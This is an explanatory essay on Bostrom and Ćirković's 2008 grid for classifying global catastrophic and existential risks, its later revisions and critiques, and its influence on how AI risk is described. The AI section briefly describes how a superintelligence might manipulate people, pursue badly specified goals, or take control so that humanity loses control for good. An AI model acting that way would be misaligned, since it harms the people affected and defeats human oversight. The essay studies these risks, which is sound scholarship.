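# Bostrom and Ćirković's Framework for Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks

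## What is a global catastrophic risk, and why study such risks together?

A global catastrophic risk is a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. The usual examples are nuclear war, a severe pandemic and a large asteroid impact. Researchers had long studied such dangers in separate communities when Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković (2008) brought them together under one name in their edited volume, *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Bostrom, a philosopher, was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Ćirković was at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade. Their introduction defines the term and sorts risks on a grid by how many people a disaster would affect and how badly.

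The editors wanted to introduce the whole range of these risks to educated readers of any discipline, and hoped to stimulate research and public discussion. Part I of the book gives background on subjects as varied as the death of stars, apocalyptic belief, cognitive bias and the insurance industry. Part II covers natural risks from super-eruptions, comets and asteroids, and radiation from space. Part III, on unintended consequences, covers climate change, pandemics, artificial intelligence, physics experiments and social collapse. Part IV, on hostile acts, covers nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarianism.

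Bostrom and Ćirković put little weight on these divisions. They point out that an earthquake is a natural event, but its death toll depends on where and how people build. They class pandemics as unintended consequences because human travel and trade spread pathogens, even though most pathogens come from nature. Famine has changed category over time. Drought may once have been the main cause, but the usual causes now are war, market failure and social breakdown.

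### A loose definition with two markers

Bostrom and Ćirković define a global catastrophic risk, loosely by their own account, as one that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". A disaster that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of economic damage, such as a major earthquake, would not count. One that killed 10 million people or did $10 trillion of damage, such as an influenza pandemic, would count even if it spared some region of the world. They deliberately leave the thousandfold range between these examples vague because they see no need yet for a precise cut-off. Both sets of figures equate one death with $1 million of damage, a rate that Bostrom and Ćirković neither mention nor defend.

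Global catastrophes have been fairly common by the upper marker. The editors' list, which they call very partial, includes the An Shi Rebellion in eighth-century China, the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the famine of the Great Leap Forward. Several of these disasters stayed largely within one country, and a famine in China is not obviously global in scale. In practice, a disaster seems to count as global if its toll is large enough.

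The markers also lack a time limit, which matters for slow disasters. HIV/AIDS was killing nearly 3 million people a year when the book appeared. One year of those deaths falls between the markers, and four years exceed the upper one. Bostrom and Ćirković think the disease would presumably qualify, and they recognise that the same reasoning extends to other causes of death. Cardiovascular disease was killing about 18 million people a year and cancer 8 million, and they attribute perhaps two-thirds of the 57 million deaths in a year to ageing. Ageing is excluded only because it is certain, while a risk may or may not happen. If it were merely probable, they write, it would be at the top of the list. They add that it would be perverse if the study of possible catastrophes drew attention away from actual ones.

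Bostrom and Ćirković use "risk" to include risks that exist only because people are ignorant. It is rational, for example, to stay out of a cave that might contain a lion, even if the cave turns out to be empty. Most experts believe that particle colliders have no chance at all of destroying the world, but the editors argue that a subjective risk remains unless one is certain of that. They treat asteroids the same way. There may be no large asteroid on course for Earth in the coming centuries, but until astronomers have mapped all the candidates, the danger is real for purposes of planning.

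### Existential risk as a subset

The editors treat existential risks, a term from a 2002 paper by Bostrom, as a subset of global catastrophic risks. An existential risk is a risk that intelligent life originating on Earth will go extinct, or that its quality of life will fall permanently and drastically below what it could have been. The editors call totalitarianism potentially existential. According to the book's chapter on the subject, a totalitarian world government could be permanent because it would have no outside rivals to bring it down.

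Bostrom and Ćirković give several reasons for treating existential risks separately. Humanity cannot recover from an existential disaster, so it has to act before the first one instead of improving safety the usual way, by studying the last accident. Humanity's survival so far is also weak evidence that such disasters are rare, because no one could be alive to observe a past in which humans had died out. This is an observation selection effect, and Ćirković devotes a chapter to it.

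The editors leave open how much worse extinction would be than a catastrophe that most people survived, because the answer depends heavily on how much weight one gives to people who might live in the future. They note that on many ethical theories that add up everyone's welfare, maximizing expected value in practice means minimizing existential risk. A reader who gives possible future people little weight will see a much smaller difference between the two outcomes.

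The editors chose a wider subject than existential risk because they thought it better to lay a broader foundation for thinking about big risks in general. The chapter on super-eruptions suggests one advantage of this choice. Researchers can study the evidence left by lesser catastrophes and near misses, but nobody would be left to study human extinction. For example, the Toba volcano in Indonesia erupted about 75,000 years ago, and according to one contested theory, the human population then fell to roughly 4,000.

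### The case for one field

Bostrom and Ćirković acknowledge that volcanic eruptions, worldwide tyrannies and runaway physics experiments seem to have little in common. They ask whether their book is as unfocused as one on gardening, matrix algebra and the history of Byzantium, and answer that it is at least somewhat more coherent.

One reason to study these risks together is that they can share causes and effects. Large asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot and fine particles into the atmosphere, blocking sunlight and cooling the climate. Harvests would then fail, so larger grain reserves would help in all three cases. The world held about two months' supply of grain when the book appeared, while a super-eruption might shorten growing seasons for several years. Larger reserves would be expensive, but the expense is easier to justify when they protect against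 several kinds of disaster. Social breakdown also links these risks. In the chapter on collapse, the economist Robin Hanson compares it to a fall on a staircase, where the later slips are more dangerous than the first. Much of the harm from a plague or a war could come from the failure of courts, banks and trade afterwards.

These links connect only some of the risks. The editors concede that the argument from social collapse does not apply to collider accidents or to superintelligent AI as the book describes it, because humanity would probably be either safe or doomed. A grain reserve would not help in those cases either. Ten years later, in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (2018), Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett, who founded the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, made nearly the same distinction. They argue that spare capacity in supply chains, stronger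 infrastructure and local food production would reduce most global catastrophic risks, and that the only exceptions are disasters that would kill everyone at the outset.

Global catastrophic risks also share problems of method. The same biases distort people's judgement of asteroids and of pandemics, and in both cases outsiders must decide how far to trust experts, some of whom have a stake in the answer. The quality of the evidence differs from risk to risk. Craters and sky surveys let astronomers estimate the frequency of impacts fairly well, whereas no comparable statistics exist for a world dictatorship. Bostrom and Ćirković nevertheless refuse to divide the subject into scientific and speculative risks. They see a continuum, and they think that a study confined to the measurable end would leave out many of the largest dangers.

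Their practical argument is the hardest to dismiss. Attention is scarce and protection costs money, so somebody has to compare. People who consider risks one at a time may fixate on whichever danger has caught the public imagination, or may adopt a precaution that lowers one risk while raising another. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner offers a rough tool for such comparisons in the chapter on public policy. Divide what society spends each year on preventing a disaster by the damage the disaster would do, and the result is the annual probability that current policy implies:

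implied probability = annual spending ÷ damage = $1 million ÷ $1 billion = 1 in 1,000

If the true probability seems higher than that, society may be spending too little. Bostrom and Ćirković warn that this is only a first attempt at an analysis. If a million dollars already buys every useful precaution, there is no reason to spend more, however likely the disaster. A careful analysis would examine what each additional dollar achieves.

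Risks can be compared in this way even if they do not resemble one another, so the worry about gardening and Byzantium does not apply. But the same comparison extends to harms that are not global catastrophic risks. Money for asteroid surveys could go to fighting malaria or to research on ageing, and the editors grant that partial progress against ageing might save more lives in expectation than completely eliminating some risks in the book. The practical argument thus supports comparing large harms of every kind. The case for grouping these particular risks has to rest on their causal links and common methods, which are real but uneven.

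In his 2009 review of the book for *Risk Analysis*, Baum already saw a single field emerging. He thought the integrated approach worth some loss of depth, though he regretted the lack of a chapter on biodiversity. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) supply firmer evidence of a field in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They searched a large bibliographic database for works that mention global catastrophic or existential risk and found 3,437. Output grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and they judge the field firmly established. The soot argument of 2008 has become a research programme within it, as studies of disasters that block sunlight dominate the food supply cluster, one of the field's ten clusters of research.

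The same survey also shows that the field is loosely connected. It has no journal of its own, and about half the documents share hardly any references with the main body of work. Faulty database records explain some of this, as does the use of "existential risk" for threats to a firm or an industry. Research on nuclear war is stronger evidence of the divide. Most of it remains separate, probably because it is decades older than the field, even though nuclear war is one of the three sources of soot in the editors' leading example.

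### How readers hardened the definition

A field also needs some agreement on what its central term means, and the loose definition of 2008 later became stricter. In his review, Baum gives the upper marker as the editors' definition, so that global catastrophes are events that cause at least roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. He does not mention the lower marker or the vague band above it. A disaster that killed 5 million people would fall short on Baum's reading, whereas Bostrom and Ćirković leave such cases open.

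Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, also present the upper marker as the 2008 definition. They call it the most widely used definition in the field, though they find its figures relatively arbitrary. They put global deaths from COVID-19 at 7 million, with upper estimates as high as 20 million. The lower figure puts the pandemic in the range that the editors left open, and the higher one makes it a clear global catastrophe. A reader who applies a strict threshold therefore has to choose between the estimates to classify the pandemic.

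Other researchers proposed higher thresholds. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation proposed the loss of at least 10% of the world's population. Luke Kemp and colleagues suggested 25% in 2022, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Today, 10% of the population is more than 800 million people, about eighty times the upper marker of 2008. The Spanish flu, one of the editors' examples, would no longer count, because even the highest estimate of 100 million deaths is only 5.4% of the people then alive. Sundaram and Mani name only two events that reached the new thresholds, the Black Death and the disputed population collapse after Toba. Bostrom and Ćirković had used the term for something that has happened many times in history, but Jehn and colleagues find that it now usually refers to a catastrophe without precedent.

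Baum and Barrett describe global catastrophic risk as the risk of significant harm to global human civilization, without setting a numerical threshold. They restore the range between the 2008 markers, although they give the dollar figures as $1 billion to $1 trillion, a tenth of the amounts in the book. They object that such numbers are arbitrary and point to no deeper reason for concern. In their view, what matters is the long-term course of civilization. After a global catastrophe, humanity might die out, survive in a diminished state until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years or so, or recover, and the number of deaths does not determine which of these happens. They prefer a definition that Baum and Itsuki Handoh proposed in 2014, under which a global catastrophe is an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state.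 Baum (2018) uses the same definition in a guide to resilience. Baum and Barrett admit that this definition does not mention long-term effects.

American law follows the same approach. In December 2022 Congress added to the U.S. Code (2022) a definition of global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale, with no figure for deaths or dollars. Congress also limited "existential risk" to human extinction, which excludes a permanent world tyranny that could count as an existential disaster in Bostrom and Ćirković's framework.

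The shift from well-being to civilization changes which events count. Ten million deaths spread across the world would meet the 2008 definition even if every government and supply chain held, but would probably not meet Baum and Barrett's, which depends on civilization's resilience. A disaster that killed fewer people but broke the systems everyone depends on might meet only Baum and Barrett's definition. Their definition arguably better captures what makes these events special, but it is much harder to apply in advance because, as they acknowledge, the aftermath of a global catastrophe is the largest area of uncertainty in the subject.

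## How does the grid sort risks, and is it consistent?

Bostrom and Ćirković compare risks by severity, which combines three variables. Scope is the number of people, or other beings that matter morally, whom a disaster would affect. Intensity is how badly they would fare. Probability is the best estimate, on present evidence, of how likely the disaster is. The grid shows only scope, on the vertical axis, and intensity, on the horizontal axis.

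### Twelve cells

The grid has twelve cells, formed by four levels of scope and three of intensity. A risk's scope can be personal (affecting one person), local, global (affecting a large part of humanity), or trans-generational (affecting everyone now alive and all the generations that could follow). Its intensity can be imperceptible (barely noticeable), endurable (significant but not completely destroying quality of life), or terminal (causing death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life).

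The personal row lists the loss of one hair, a stolen car and a fatal car crash. The local row lists congestion from one extra vehicle, a recession in a country and genocide. The global row lists warming of 0.001°C, the Spanish flu and ageing, which has a question mark, presumably because ageing is certain. Human extinction is in the top right corner.

Global catastrophic risks fill the four cells where scope is global or trans-generational and intensity is endurable or terminal. Existential risks fill one of these, the trans-generational and terminal cell.

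Both axes could be extended. A disaster would be "cosmic" in scope if it also ended the chance of intelligent or self-aware beings arising anywhere in Earth's future light cone, the region of the universe that events here could ever affect. One collider accident that the book considers would qualify, because the experiment would change the state of the vacuum and the change would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light. On the other axis, a fate worse than death would be "hellish". The editors suggest permanent and extreme forms of slavery or mind control as examples. S-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, would belong in the same region. The editors don't draw either extension in full, and the hellish one makes sense only on theories of value that allow for states worse than death.

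### What changed between 2002 and 2013

The 2008 grid enlarged one from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom enlarged it again in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

| | 2002 | 2008 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | personal, local, global | personal, local, global, trans-generational | personal, local, global, trans-generational, pan-generational |
| Horizontal axis | intensity: endurable, terminal | intensity: imperceptible, endurable, terminal | severity: imperceptible, endurable, crushing |
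| Cells | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| Existential risk | global and terminal | trans-generational and terminal | pan-generational and crushing |

In the 2002 grid, "global" meant all of humankind and its successors, so the definition already included future generations. Ageing is a problem for that definition because it kills people everywhere, which seems to make it global and terminal, and therefore existential, even though humanity continues. The 2008 grid added a trans-generational row, which separated the deaths of the people now alive from the end of humanity. "Global" could then mean a large part of humanity, and so include a pandemic that spares some regions. The 2008 grid also added an imperceptible column for trivial harms.

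The 2008 version also had a gap. A dark age of five centuries would outlast everyone now alive but would not affect all future generations, so it fell between "global" and "trans-generational". Bostrom closed the gap in 2013 by redefining "trans-generational" as affecting numerous generations and adding a new top level, "pan-generational", for risks that affect all or almost all generations. The 2013 figure includes a dark age as an example.

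Bostrom also replaced "terminal" with "crushing", which is a better name because the column had always included outcomes people survive. In 2002, his examples of a terminal outcome for one person included severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. He renamed "intensity" to "severity", which was less helpful because in 2008 "severity" had meant the overall gravity of a risk, including its probability. The 2013 paper calls overall gravity "seriousness".

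### Probability, the undrawn axis

Bostrom and Ćirković note that probability could be a third axis. They also count subjective risks, such as a cave that might contain a lion. Bostrom made the same point in 2002 using the first atomic bomb test. There was some concern at the time that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but he still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk.

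A risk can thus move along the third axis without leaving its cell. When the book appeared, the Spaceguard project was trying to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre by the end of 2008. Bostrom and Ćirković expected the finished survey to lower the probability of a large impact considerably, but the probability would rise sharply if the survey found an asteroid on course for Earth. The damage from an impact would be the same in both cases.

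Probability estimates can also be mistaken, and for very unlikely disasters this may matter more than the estimate itself. Drawing on work by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, Bostrom argues in the 2013 paper that one must allow for a hidden flaw in the analysis. If X is the disaster and A the analysis, then:

P(X) = P(X if A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X if A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)

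Suppose physicists calculate a 1 in a billion chance of a collider disaster, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their analysis is flawed, in which case the chance of disaster would be 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flawed analysis then contributes a risk of 1 in 10 million, which is about a hundred times the physicists' figure and nearly all of the total risk.

### Why a cell is not a priority

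Multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do gives its expected severity. Bostrom and Ćirković point out that global catastrophic risks are by definition the largest in scope but need not be the largest in expected severity. Some invented figures show why:

regional earthquake: 1 in 10 per year × 300,000 deaths = 30,000 expected deaths a year

global pandemic: 1 in 1,000 per year × 20 million deaths = 20,000 expected deaths a year

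The pandemic would be far worse and is higher on the grid, but the earthquake has the greater expected severity unless the probability of the pandemic rises above 1.5 in 1,000. Real hazards can be just as far apart on the grid and still be close in expected harm. In the book's chapter on comets and asteroids, the astronomer William Napier estimates that impacts are about as dangerous to the average person as air travel. A plane crash is a local disaster, while a large impact could be global or worse.

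The expected loss from extinction depends on whether future people are counted, and the grid gives no basis for deciding. A one-in-a-million annual chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year, fewer than in either example above. But the 2013 paper also counts people who would never be born. If a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lived about a century, there would be 10^16 future lives. The same one-in-a-million chance would then mean an expected loss of 10 billion lives a year.

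Yacov Haimes, a systems engineer who wrote the book's chapter on complex systems, also finds a single expected value too constraining as a summary of risk. He argues that decision makers often prefer to see the probability of outcomes in each range of severity separately. This approach suits hazards that vary widely in severity, such as nuclear war. Bostrom's 2002 paper classifies all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union as an existential risk in its time, but a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as a local terminal risk for the cities under attack. Each possible nuclear war therefore has its own cell in the grid and its own probability.

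According to the 2013 paper, risks of equal probability grow more serious towards the upper right of the grid. The grid therefore ranks only some pairs of risks. A warming of 0.001°C, for example, is above and to the left of a fatal car crash, so their positions alone don't show which is worse.

Bostrom and Ćirković's remarks on disease and ageing show that a risk's place in the grid is a poor guide to its urgency. When they wrote, infectious disease was killing about 15 million people a year, roughly a quarter of all deaths, and three-quarters of the victims lived in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Ageing killed more than twice as many, and its question mark in the grid is no reason to neglect it. Personal and local misfortunes such as hunger, predation and small-scale violence have also killed far more people throughout history than global cataclysms have. Progress against them helped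 raise world life expectancy from about 50 in the early twentieth century to 64, and Bostrom and Ćirković think such gains may outweigh the global risks that technology has added.

The risk with the largest expected severity doesn't always deserve the most money. Some risks are beyond anyone's control, and some remedies cost too much or are themselves dangerous. A small risk can deserve priority if its solution is cheap. Bostrom and Ćirković give the example of ozone depletion, which was well on its way to being solved.

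Bostrom does give existential risks special priority in 2013, but to do so he needs a further argument about the value of future lives. His rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe when acting for the good of humanity as a whole. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects the rule on the ground that many actions could substantially improve the long-term future in other ways, though both sides could accept the same grid.

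### Torres's objections

In early 2015 the philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, criticised the 2008 grid in two essays and proposed a replacement. The main complaint, made in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres 2015), is that the personal, local and global levels of the vertical axis describe reach in space, while the trans-generational level brings in time. A harm can be narrow in space and still last for generations. For example, a survivable mutation in the cells that produce eggs or sperm might affect one person at a time and pass down a family indefinitely. The grid has no cell for such a harm, which would be personal, endurable and trans-generational.

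Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, gave space and time separate axes. One records how many people a disaster affects at a given moment, the other how many it affects over a stretch of time. "Generational" means lasting for one or a few generations, and "trans-generational" means more or less permanent. With three levels of space, two of time and two of intensity, the new scheme also has twelve cells. These are some of its examples:

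| Example | Space | Time | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivable skin cancer | personal | generational | endurable |
| Survivable heritable mutation | personal | trans-generational | endurable |
| Superstorm Sandy (2012) | local | generational | endurable |
| Volcanic winter after the Toba eruption | global | generational | endurable |
| Permanent, oppressive world government | global | trans-generational | endurable |
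| Ageing | global | generational | terminal |
| Engineered pandemic that kills everyone | global | trans-generational | terminal |

The objection about space and time is somewhat weaker if the grid is only a rough diagram. Bostrom and Ćirković call their categories qualitative, and they define scope as the number of people affected. If we simply count people, a mutation that runs through one family for twenty generations affects a modest number and could go in the local row. But this count doesn't distinguish a brief local disaster from a lasting one. The 2013 revision did not change this, because Bostrom added his new level to the same axis.

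Torres's scheme is therefore better for anyone who cares how long a local harm lasts. But it has only two levels of time, and Torres sets aside Bostrom's pan-generational level in a note, so the five-century dark age again has no clear place. Torres's first essay calls the effects of the Hiroshima bombing trans-generational because several generations have dealt with them, but that would not be enough under the second essay's definition.

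Torres also complains that the definition of an existential risk counts permanence twice, because a trans-generational harm already affects every future generation and a terminal harm that leaves survivors must also be permanent. The redundancy is harmless, and the second "permanent" is needed in the lower rows, where it distinguishes, for example, a life sentence from a year in prison. Bostrom kept it in 2013. The first essay raises the more serious worry that "permanent" excludes a civilisation that is crippled for a billion years and then recovers. The 2013 version eases this problem, since pan-generational harm need only affect almost all future generations.

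The change from "terminal" to "crushing" had already addressed another of Torres's objections, that some "terminal" outcomes are survivable. Torres prefers to keep "terminal" but limit it to its dictionary meaning of death or extinction. A permanent world tyranny then counts as "endurable". Torres still wants to call the worst such tyrannies existential, because humanity could neither recover nor learn from them. Existential risks therefore take up one whole cell and an unmarked part of another, whereas Bostrom's wider column keeps them together.

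Torres's remaining objection is that an imperceptible harm is just a very mild endurable one, so the two should not be neighbours on the same axis. That is true in ordinary English, but Bostrom and Ćirković define an endurable harm as a significant one, which excludes anything barely noticeable. The extra column for imperceptible harms also marks the edge of the catastrophic region. Torres removes it and counts every event of global scope as a global catastrophic risk, which, taken literally, would include a warming of 0.001°C.

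### Whose fate does the grid measure?

Ageing exposes an ambiguity about whether intensity depends on what happens to individuals or to the group, and neither the 2013 revision nor Torres's scheme removes it. In 2002 Bostrom defined intensity by what happens to each individual in the group, but he called a conventional world war endurable because humanity could eventually recover, which is a judgement about the group. The 2008 examples also mix the two standards. The Spanish flu was terminal for the at least 20 million to 50 million people it killed. It belongs in the endurable column only because most people who caught it survived, or because humanity as a whole survived.

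If humanity's survival is the test, ageing is endurable too. If individuals are the test, ageing kills most people in every generation and will go on doing so unless medicine defeats it. Read literally, that makes it trans-generational and terminal, the cell for existential risks. Torres avoids this result by calling ageing generational, on the ground that the population does not grow old and die. But Torres's time axis is supposed to record how many people a harm affects over time, and for ageing the answer is nearly everyone. The definition of existential risk settles the matter better than either grid, because it refers to the fate of intelligent life as a whole. (Whether a future in which people never conquer ageing would count as lost potential is a separate dispute.)

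Genocide raises a similar difficulty. In the 2008 figure it is local and terminal, but the editors' list of past global catastrophes includes the Nazi genocides. Likewise, in 2002 Bostrom gave the annihilation of several Indian nations as an example of a local terminal disaster, but the 2008 list includes the decimation of the whole Native American population by smallpox and other diseases.

Bostrom partly answers this in his 2002 paper, where he writes that a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would be a global endurable disaster for humanity and could be a local terminal one for the groups it persecuted. The same event can therefore belong in two cells, depending on which population is considered. The label in the figure is also generic, and many genocides kill far fewer than 10 million people, the toll the editors use for their list.

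This does not remove the conflict, because the list goes by total deaths, while global scope in the figure requires a risk to affect a "large part" of the world's population. Ten million people were only about 0.15% of that population in 2008. The 2013 definitions make the conflict worse, because they describe a local risk as one that affects a region or a distinct group, and the victims of a genocide are a distinct group however many of them die. Bostrom and Ćirković acknowledge that their list depends on how one separates and classifies misfortunes. To make the figure agree with the list, they would have to count a large enough death toll as global scope, even when all the victims belong to one people.

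## What did the framework contribute to the way AI risk is described?

None of the twelve cells in the 2008 grid has an example involving artificial intelligence, although the book has a chapter on the subject. Later writers on AI still borrowed from the framework, mostly taking the idea of existential risk from Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers. Those who reprint a grid use the 2013 version. The 2008 book's clearest contribution is its loose idea of a catastrophic risk, which some AI researchers have picked up secondhand.

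### AI in the 2008 book

Bostrom and Ćirković wrote that AI, unlike pandemic disease, was not an ongoing or imminent global catastrophic risk, and that its seriousness was more open to dispute. But they thought that in the long term, AI surpassing the human brain in general intelligence was one of the main challenges to humanity's future, arguably the main one. They considered the risk from superintelligence virtually zero at the time, because the technology did not exist, but thought it could be extremely severe in the future.

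The grid is compatible with both judgements because it leaves out probability. A superintelligence that wiped out humanity would belong in the top right cell even if nobody could yet build one. The grid also leaves out timing, although Bostrom and Ćirković asked their contributors to consider how each risk might change over time.

The grid also leaves out benefits. Bostrom and Ćirković think a superintelligence with the right goals could remove many other risks, and the title of the book's chapter on AI describes it as both a positive and a negative factor in global risk. Delaying AI could therefore lower one risk while leaving others higher than necessary. The editors had this kind of trade-off in mind when they argued for studying risks together.

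The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the chapter. According to the editors' summary, he treats a superintelligence as an extremely powerful optimization process that could manipulate the world, including people, to achieve whatever goals it had. Its designers would have to make those goals match genuine human values, and they could fail in two ways. In a philosophical failure, they choose a goal that seems attractive but is misguided or morally worthless, and the AI achieves it. In a technical failure, the AI pursues something other than what they wanted because they specified the goal badly or built the goal system wrongly. Yudkowsky regards both as very serious existential risks and concludes that people must learn how to give a superintelligence the right goals before they learn how to build one.

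Yudkowsky also argues that superintelligence could arrive very suddenly. The editors separate the speed of this change from its date. Computers might take a long time to match the reasoning of an average person and then very little time to far surpass it. The statement that AI was not imminent therefore did not imply plenty of warning.

That statement is now out of date. By 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of several leading AI companies had signed a declaration that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Koessler and Schuett, 2023, *Risk assessment at AGI companies*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide range of cognitive tasks. The 2008 introduction had used pandemics as the contrasting case.

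Some recent writers are more guarded about the most extreme outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human control deserve examination but are not established forecasts. They say many of the scenarios depend on capabilities that no system has yet demonstrated or on social conditions that may never arise. AI is already causing smaller harms, which belong in the personal and local rows of the grid. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite a public database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, such as car crashes and biased hiring.

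### The Oxford survey of 2008

Bostrom and Ćirković launched their book in July 2008 at a conference in Oxford, which the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* (2008) advertised as a meeting of leading experts on a range of risks. Participants received an informal survey asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the median answers at three levels of harm. These are the results for AI and four other risks, with a last column that divides the extinction figure by the figure for a million deaths:

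| Risk | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 million dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 in 2 |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 1 in 5 |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 1 in 15 |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 1 in 30 |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1 in 1,200 |

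AI and nanotechnology weapons tied for the highest median chance of causing extinction, although neither superintelligence nor molecular nanotechnology existed. By participants' median estimates, a natural pandemic was six times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but AI was a hundred times as likely to kill everyone. This roughly fits the editors' view that superintelligence would probably leave humanity either safe or doomed, although the estimates leave some room for an AI disaster that kills millions without causing extinction. The ratios are only a rough guide, because dividing one median by another does not show what any single respondent believed.

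The survey is weak evidence about the risks themselves, and better evidence of what a group already interested in catastrophes thought in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they warn of several biases, including the tendency to overrate whatever comes easily to mind. They plot individual answers but do not say how many people replied. Since the meeting covered risks ranging from asteroids to terrorism, many participants were presumably guessing about AI from outside the field.

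The survey also reduced the grid's two axes to one, because Sandberg and Bostrom asked only about deaths. It had no column for a disaster that people survived in permanent misery. Its best-known figure, a 19% median chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes, is therefore not an estimate of existential risk as Bostrom defines it. Some respondents seem to have noticed the gap, since several proposed adding a totalitarian world government to the list.

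Participants disagreed about what to recommend to policymakers on AI and other emerging technologies. Some wanted governments to avoid funding these technologies, while others wanted crash programmes to ensure that the right people controlled them and could use them against other catastrophic risks.

### What later accounts of AI risk borrowed

Grey and Segerie's chapter in an AI safety textbook is the clearest case of a description of AI risk derived from the framework. It reprints Bostrom's grid, with five levels of scope and three of severity, from "imperceptible" to "crushing". The chapter credits the grid to Bostrom and dates it 2012, but the terms are from his 2013 paper, not the 2008 grid.

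Grey and Segerie use a simpler classification, which arranges AI risks by severity in a single sequence, from individual and local harms through catastrophic risks to existential ones. A risk becomes catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population and is geographically widespread. This threshold resembles the one that the Global Challenges Foundation proposed in 2016, except that it counts people affected instead of people killed. This difference is why the 1918 influenza, which they list as a catastrophe, meets the threshold. It killed far fewer than 10% of people but infected a large share of them.

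Some of their AI examples, such as a cyberattack that cripples a single nation's financial system, are harder to reconcile with the threshold. Since 10% of the world is more than 800 million people, only an attack on India or China could affect enough people within the country's own borders. An attack on the United States would also have to do extensive damage abroad to reach it. Bostrom and Ćirković avoided such difficulties by leaving their boundary vague.

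Koessler and Schuett cite the 2008 book for their definition of catastrophic risk. They define it, loosely by their own account, as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. They also cite three other works for this definition, including 2004 books by Richard Posner and Martin Rees, who both wrote for the 2008 volume. For existential risk, which they treat as a type of catastrophic risk, they cite Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers and a later book by Toby Ord. They cite Yudkowsky's chapter separately, among works on how a power-seeking AI might take control.

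Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, repeats Koessler and Schuett's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word and cites only them for it. Chin takes the definition of existential risk from Ord and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, as the 2008 introduction does. The link to the 2008 book is indirect, and the death toll in the definition has changed. "Several million" deaths falls within the range that Bostrom and Ćirković left undecided, below their upper marker of 10 million.

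Chin's article describes each AI risk along seven dimensions instead of using the grid. These include whether anyone intends the harm, whether humans or AI systems cause it, and whether it comes from one system or from several interacting. None of the seven measures how many people suffer or how badly. The dimension called "reach" distinguishes harms that stay with the people involved in an activity from those that spread to outsiders, so it differs from scope despite the similar name.

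Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend that AI companies use risk matrices, which look much like Bostrom's grid. But a typical risk matrix plots a risk's consequences against its likelihood, while the grid splits consequences into two axes and omits likelihood. Koessler and Schuett chose their techniques from an international risk assessment standard and from practice in other industries, so there is no reason to trace their matrix to Bostrom.

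Sienicki and Sienicki move furthest away from ranking outcomes by damage. They take the broad idea of existential harm from Bostrom's 2002 paper and divide it into human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent loss of human control over the future. They call these a family of endpoints because no single scale can rank them. For example, a large and healthy population might have lost all influence over its future, while the few survivors of an enormous disaster might still be able to rebuild.

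This objection applies to the survey's three levels of death and to Grey and Segerie's sequence, but less to the grid, which already allows a harm to be existential without killing anyone. However, the grid puts all three endpoints in one cell, so it does not show what would survive.

Their account also loosens the relation between catastrophe and existential risk. They calculate the total probability of an existential outcome in two parts:

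P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without catastrophe)

Q is the chance of escaping all three endpoints once a civilization-scale catastrophe has happened. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and Q is 90%, the first part of the risk is 1%. If there is also a 2% chance that people gradually and permanently lose control without any catastrophe, the total is 3%, most of it from this gradual loss. (These figures are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates.) In the 2008 framework, every existential risk is by definition also a global catastrophic risk. The two accounts are compatible if a slow loss of control counts as serious damage to human well-being, which is debatable when people remain prosperous.

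### Fates worse than extinction

The grid had its most direct effect on the study of s-risks, which are risks of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. In *S-risks*, Daniel (2017) introduced the idea to an audience of effective altruists, representing the Foundational Research Institute, which worked mainly on reducing such risks. He set out Bostrom's two dimensions, scope and severity, and defined s-risks as having the largest possible values of both.

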